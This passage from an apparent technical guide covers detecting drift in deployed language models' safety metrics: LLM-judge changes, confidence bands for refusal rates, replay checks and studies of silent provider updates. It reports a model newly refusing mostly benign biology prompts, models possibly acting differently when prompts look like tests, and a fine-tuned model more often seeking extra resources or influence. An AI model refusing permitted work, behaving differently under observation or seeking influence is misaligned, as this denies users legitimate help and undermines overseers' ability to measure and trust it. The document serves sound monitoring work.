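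The method has several limits. Human scores become outdated if the team's standards change. The anchor monitor pools all topics, so it may miss a judge that changed only on one topic, such as code. It also tests the average gap, so it can miss a judge that ranks answers differently while keeping the same average.

Li's experiments also reused stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. Live judges are less consistent. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same model version and settings. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. With a live judge, the original average gap is therefore only an estimate, and its error will eventually cause an e-process to raise an alarm even if the judge hasn't changed. Averaging several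 initial passes over the anchors and allowing a small tolerance can reduce the problem.

### Which slices and which dates

Before investigating causes, the team needs to know where and when the curve moved. The joint band's 5% error rate covers all 40 slices, so the team can report a change in every slice whose band excludes the baseline. The remaining slices may also have changed, by amounts too small to detect.

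When slices overlap, a single fault can raise more than one curve. For example, a fault in medical questions in Spanish can raise both the Spanish curve and the medical curve. The team can split both slices to find the affected part. Because it chose that comparison after seeing the data, it should confirm the result on the following week's requests.

For dates, *Inverse set estimation and inversion of simultaneous confidence intervals* (2022) turns the question around and asks when the true curve was above a level $c$. With $L_s(t)$ and $U_s(t)$ as the band's lower and upper edges, the answer lies between two sets:

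$$\{(s,t): L_s(t)\ge c\}\ \subseteq\ \{(s,t): p_s(t)\ge c\}\ \subseteq\ \{(s,t): U_s(t)\ge c\}.$$

The first set contains the slices and dates that were surely above the level, and the last contains those that may have been. Whenever the band contains all the true curves, both inclusions hold for every level at once, so the team may choose $c$ after seeing the data. The R package *SCoRES* (2025) computes these sets. Ding and Zhou's regions over time and a covariate can be read the same way and could show, for example, which prompt lengths are affected and when.

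Slow drift is hard to date. If a refusal rate rises steadily from 3% to 5% over 26 weeks, it passes 4% in week 13. If the band's half-width is 0.74 points, its upper edge typically reaches 4% after about 3 weeks and its lower edge after about 23, so the team can say only that the rate passed 4% sometime in that window of about 19 weeks.

A sudden step from 3% to 5% is easier to date. The band's upper edge reaches 4% about ten days before the step, and its lower edge reaches 4% about ten days after. The 95% guarantee does not strictly apply, because smoothing spreads the step over five weeks. A better method is to fit a single step to the unsmoothed daily rates and choose the date that gives the best fit. If requests are independent, this finds the exact day a little over half the time and comes within two days about 90% of the time. For a step half as large, the typical error is about four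 times as long.

### Three checks on one alarm

Suppose the band for the medical slice no longer contains the 3% baseline, and the daily refusal rate appears to jump on day 120. The judge marked 240 of 8,000 answers as refusals in the four weeks before that date and 400 of 8,000 in the four weeks after it. The measured rate rose by 2.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.31 points.

The team can now run three checks, each letting one possible cause vary while holding the others fixed. The results in the table are invented.

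| Check | Held fixed | Free to change | Share of the rise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore old answers with the current judge | Requests and answers | Judge | 0.5 points | 0.15 points |
| Replay old prompts and score them with a frozen judge | Requests and judge | Model | 0.9 points | 0.30 points |
| Compare the mix of requests | Refusal rate of each type | Traffic | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |

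**The judge.** The team has 100 borderline answers, which give some information and withhold the rest. Human labellers marked none of them as refusals. The original judge marked two as refusals, and the current judge marks the same two and ten more. Borderline answers make up 5% of the slice, so the change in the judge adds $10\% \times 5\% = 0.5$ percentage points to the measured refusal rate.

Clear answers make up 92% of the slice, so a change in even 1% of their scores would add almost a full point. Rescoring a hundred of them would not be enough to rule this out, so the team rescores 2,000 and compares the results with the original judge's stored scores. No score has changed, which limits the contribution from clear answers to about 0.14 points with 95% confidence. The team needs human labels only to decide which version of the judge is right, not to detect a change. It should also rescore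 some clear refusals, though these are only 3% of the slice.

Detecting a large shift takes far fewer items than detecting a small one. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays revealed four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. Zhang and Yang propose a procedure that uses about 200 judge calls. It checks first whether the scores have collapsed to a few values, then whether the order of the items has changed by more than it does when the same judge runs twice, and finally whether the average has moved. Recalibration can correct only a shift in the average. If the order has changed, the team has to rescore its old data with the new judge, and if the scores have collapsed, it should not use the new judge.

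To check whether the model changed, the team sends it 2,000 medical prompts from before day 120, with the same earlier turns and retrieved documents. A frozen judge scores the old and new answers. The current model refuses 27 prompts that it used to answer and answers 9 that it used to refuse, a net rise of 18 refusals, or 0.9 percentage points. Using the same prompts both times roughly halves the standard error compared with using two independent samples.

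A frozen judge should be a model that the team runs from its own saved copy. A fixed version name at a provider is less secure because the model can become unavailable, as one of Sunkavalli's judges did in the middle of the study. The frozen judge can be imperfect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that a constant bias cancels when the same judge scores a model before and after a change. However, the judge will miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

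Kaplan also recommends a null test, in which the same model answers every prompt twice. The difference between the two runs shows how much apparent drift comes from randomness alone. The smallest change that a comparison detects 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.84 points for these 2,000 prompts. Detecting a change half that size would take four times as many prompts.

The traffic changed at day 120, when the share of medical requests that were sensitive rose from 12.5% to 18.75%. If the model refuses 2% of ordinary requests and 10% of sensitive ones, as in the earlier example, the new mix raises the slice's refusal rate from 3.0% to 3.5%. Standardising to the old mix removes this increase of 0.5 percentage points.

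The three contributions add up to 1.9 points, and the remaining 0.1 is much smaller than its standard error of 0.46. Even without noise, the parts may not add up exactly, because a stricter judge has a larger effect if the model also starts giving more borderline answers. Here the team should correct the judge, record the change in traffic and look for the cause of the model's 0.9-point rise. If the three checks had left most of the rise unexplained, a change in logging would have been the next possible cause to check.

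### Silent changes that replayed prompts have found

Replaying the same prompts on successive models can show which requests a new model treats differently. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent 141 biology research prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 newly refused 23 prompts, 21 of them benign, and still refused all those previously refused. The refusal rate for benign prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. An overall refusal rate would not have shown that almost all the newly refused prompts were benign.

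Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, looked for unannounced changes in models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. About every two weeks, they asked the models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%.

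These jumps involve very few pages, only two in the case of abortion. The system watches 52 categories on several models, so some jumps of that size will occur by chance. To check, Dai and colleagues repeated some of the prompts 100 times on GPT-4.1, whose abortion refusals had also risen. The model explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and never refused an unrelated control page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular checks had never recorded a refusal of that page. These results support a real change on abortion, but they also show that a single replay per prompt is unreliable.

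Their system recognises most refusals using a list of phrases compiled from each model's first answers. Like a frozen judge, the list does not change, but it can miss refusals if a model begins to word them differently.

Other methods detect a change without measuring its effect on safety. *You've Changed* (2025) uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare text generated from the same prompts at different times. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities of the first word fragment in the reply. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They had no independent record to check these against, and the providers they contacted either did not reply or declined to give details.

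Many services do not reveal these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, instead search for prompts where two fragments are almost equally likely to begin the reply, so that a tiny change in the model can change which is more likely. They sent up to five such prompts to each of 53 services, repeating each prompt three times a day. Three identical replies to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, because they occur by chance a quarter of the time when two fragments are equally likely. They therefore counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight in 23 days, and one provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, a switch to an entirely different model.

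Both methods cost less than a dollar per service per year when run hourly. They can react to a single step of further training, which may not affect any safety metric, so their alarms should prompt a replay of the safety prompts rather than a rollback. They also help date a sudden change. The band alone places it within about 20 days, and an hourly check can narrow this to a day or so.

### What fixed prompts miss

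A replay tests the model only in the settings the team uses. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful, then measured the share of test questions on which it declined to seek extra resources or influence. With reasoning switched on, that share was 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice, a difference too small to detect. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower. If some of the chat service's traffic runs with little or no reasoning, the team has to replay its prompts that way too.

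A single overall score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's average over seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted. The choice of server also matters because the unmodified model's results varied by up to 3 points between servers. A replay that always reaches the same healthy server would miss a routing fault that affects only some users.

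Models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Two judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how test-like they seemed. The most test-like questions drifted no less than the others, but Kaplan could not rule out an effect. Sampling prompts from real traffic reduces this risk but requires users' consent.

Short prompts cannot reproduce faults that depend on a session's history. To catch the Claude Code fault that deleted earlier reasoning, a replay would have had to leave the session idle for over an hour. Old prompts also leave out the kinds of requests that users have only recently begun to make. The team can add a few new prompts each month, but it should keep running the original set too, because replacing prompts changes the measurement just as replacing the judge does.
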